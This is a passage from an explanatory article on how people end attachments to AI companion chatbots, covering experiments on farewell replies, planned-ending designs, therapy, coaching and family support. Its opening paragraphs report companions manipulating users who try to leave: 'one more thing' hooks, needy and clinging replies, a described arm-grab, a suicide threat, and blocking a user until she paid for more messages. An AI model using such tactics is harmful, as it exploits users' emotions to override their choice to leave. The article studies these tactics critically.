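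People stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, or because clinging and controlling replies made some of them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of people who wrote again, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. After a chatbot described grabbing one person by the arm, that person offered to come back after eight that evening.

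A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the "one more thing" tactic worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the needy reply and 74 after the grab. It was 43 after the promise of one more thing, which was not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. Market pressure alone is therefore unlikely to remove the tactic that held people longest, because it did not make them more inclined to quit. The needy reply and the grab may drive some users away, so banning them could keep those users on the app.

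Guilt did not explain why any of the participants in these experiments stayed, but they had only just met the chatbot, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually needs an established relationship. Interviews by Chen and Hiniker suggest what guilt can do in such a relationship. A 21-year-old woman wanted to break up with a Character.AI companion that had become insulting and possessive. It replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it was not a real person, but the message frightened her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role and not from anything the company designed.

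A second woman had turned to Replika for support and decided to delete it after an exam, because she no longer needed the help. Her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything" and wonder whether to keep the app, but she did end the relationship. When she logged in again years later to take part in the study, the companion wrote that it had missed her. A third participant wanted to leave an app called Kindroid but went back because its moving, talking characters seemed so lifelike.

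Some obstacles are built into the app. According to Shen and colleagues, Character.AI warned users who tried to delete their account that they would lose "the love that we shared". One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had an AI boyfriend that blocked her during arguments. She used up her free messages winning it back, and then had to pay for more.

Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the interviews, so people can get past such obstacles. The researchers recruited participants on forums and approached some who had posted about their relationships, so they cannot estimate how often companions resist a break-up. Still, their proposal that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully would be easy to adopt and has no obvious downside for the user. It would mainly help people who already want to leave, because it gives nobody else a reason to, and a user who leaves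 easily may still miss the companion.

### Planned endings

*"Death" of a Chatbot*, a paper by MIT designers, recommends that apps include an ending in their design from the start, because users who choose the ending themselves seem to find more closure. According to the paper, no major platform has done this, and users instead get silence, an unexplained change or a standard announcement.

The first companion they sketch is a cloud with few human features and a fixed life span, which users know about from the outset. This is meant to give users a definite ending, so that they don't wonder whether the companion still exists. Another design sets personal goals that the user works towards through real relationships. In a third, the user practises difficult conversations in role-plays that the app clearly marks as fiction. At the end of its life, the companion leaves the user with social skills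 to use in relationships with people.

The designers chose the dual process model of grief, developed by Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, in which a grieving person moves back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with life. An app based on it would give users time to look back on the relationship and help them make plans that do not involve the companion. The designers rejected the five stages of grief because those assume steady progress towards acceptance, and a companion's loss is seldom so clear. They were also wary of the idea that mourners should keep a continuing bond with the dead, since it could encourage users to go on dwelling on the companion.

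These are prototypes for other designers to discuss, and the paper's method does not include a trial with users. Some indirect evidence on fixed life spans comes from a study by Kirk and colleagues. Participants became attached even though they had signed up for only four weeks, and their separation distress rose over the month. A known end date evidently doesn't prevent attachment, though it may make the loss easier to understand.

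An app also has to set a fixed life span before the user becomes attached. Someone who has had a companion for two years and learns that it will expire next month is in much the same position as the users who had two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's retirement. It would probably be better to let existing users choose whether and when to end the relationship. An app could offer them a last conversation and a copy of their chats. It could also offer to lock the account afterwards, since many people who delete an app later reinstall it.

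Users could also taper, for example by talking every other day and then once a week. That would give them time to find other company and might avoid the shock of a sudden loss. But each session gives them another chance to change their mind, and a companion that begs them to stay would make quitting much harder. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users who want to quit to a taper or a single farewell, then checking how many in each group had gone back after six months.

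### Coaches, therapists and families

Some people seek outside help from coaches such as Amelia Miller, who works with people who want to change their relationship with AI. A coach can look at what a particular user gets from a companion and suggest other ways of getting it, which a standard notice cannot do. But people who pay for a coach already want to change, so it would be unclear from their progress how much the coaching had helped.

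Therapists could borrow from treatments for behavioural addictions such as gambling. Shen and colleagues list four that have worked: therapy that teaches people to cope with urges, medication that can reduce cravings, monitoring that makes them accountable to someone, and peer groups that offer support from others with the same problem. Monitoring has also shown promise for heavy smartphone use. Companion users already have peer groups on Reddit and in the Human Line Project.

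These treatments aim to change behaviour, so they would transfer better to a user who cannot stop opening the app than to one who uses a companion for half an hour a day and grieves at the thought of losing it. Researchers also disagree about whether chatbot addiction exists. Critics cited by Shen and colleagues see too little evidence that people suffer serious consequences, and warn against treating ordinary habits as illnesses. Shen and colleagues reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed also does harm.

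Grief therapy deals with the attachment more directly, but it assumes that the person has lost someone. It could help a user after a farewell or a shutdown, though a user who still has the companion and wants to keep it has nothing to grieve yet.

Research on human break-ups may be more relevant. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which adults in the United States and Britain had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a relationship that had ended. The researchers aimed to recruit 220 people, measured their distress a week later, and report a lasting reduction. Like a disclosure, the method works on beliefs, but it targets the person's beliefs about their own break-up rather than a general fact. However, the comparison group only filled in questionnaires, so some of the benefit may have come from simply having a chatbot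 to talk to. The participants had also lost human partners, whereas someone who leaves an AI companion can return to it at any hour.

Users who turn to one chatbot to get over another risk becoming attached to the new one. The approach has worked at least once, though, for the user who had a non-romantic assistant help draw up rules against going back.

The evidence supports a few modest suggestions for families. Arguing about what the companion is may not achieve much, since most users already know it is artificial. Spending time with the user is more likely to help. Exit counsellors also worked mainly by strengthening relationships that a cult member already had. Shen told UBC News that users should pause and check in with someone they trust if a chatbot starts to replace sleep, relationships or daily routines. Relatives can watch for the same signs. Parents of teenagers can also use the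 controls that companies such as OpenAI provide, though a teenager who suddenly loses a companion may be very upset and will need somebody to talk to.

### Attachments that need no treatment

All these methods assume that the attachment is a problem, but often it may not be. Kirk and colleagues write that growing attachment is "not necessarily concerning", even when people enjoy the conversations less. Early excitement also fades in long human relationships while a healthy bond deepens. The designers of the planned endings also do not regard bonds with companions as harmful in themselves.

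Some users describe benefits. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 20-year-old autistic man, felt that his family did not understand him. His companion wrote as if it were autistic too, and he found this helped his mental health enough to be worth the $40 he paid. A user in the British Columbia study credited a chatbot with helping them work through trauma and seek medical help. If users like these sleep well, see friends and keep up with work, weakening the attachment would take away a comfort without helping them.

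But users may be poor judges of their own case. The autistic man had also wanted to leave the app and found that he couldn't. The British trial also found no detectable gain in emotional or social health from relationship-seeking chatbots, so users can't be sure a chatbot has helped them just because they feel it has. OpenAI's definition draws a reasonable line because it is based on whether the attachment harms the user rather than how strong it is, so a person can love a companion a great deal without crossing it.

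For attachments that do cause harm, the methods differ in what they try to change. The table includes reminders for comparison.

| Method | Target | Evidence | Known or likely risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that the companion is artificial | Belief | Trial with new users, no detectable effect | May sadden isolated users |
| Reframing conversation | Belief and feeling | Trial after human break-ups | New attachment to the helping chatbot |
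| Less affectionate companion | Feeling | Trial with new users, company tests of replies | Grief if the change is sudden |
| Grief therapy | Feeling | Research on bereavement | Little use before the relationship ends |
| Deleting the app or tapering | Behaviour | Forum posts with mixed results for deletion, tapering only a suggestion | Relapse and distress |
| Plain goodbyes | Behaviour | Experiments with new users, interviews | None apparent |
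| Coaching and addiction treatment | Behaviour | Research on other addictions | Cost, and treating a harmless habit as an illness |
| Planned endings | Feeling and behaviour | Forum posts, design proposals | Grief, especially if the company sets the date |
| Friends and other relationships | Circumstances | Forum posts from four attached users | Rejection, and discouragement if it fails |
| Hobbies and other outlets | Circumstances | Forum posts, nearly all from role-players | May not meet a need for company |
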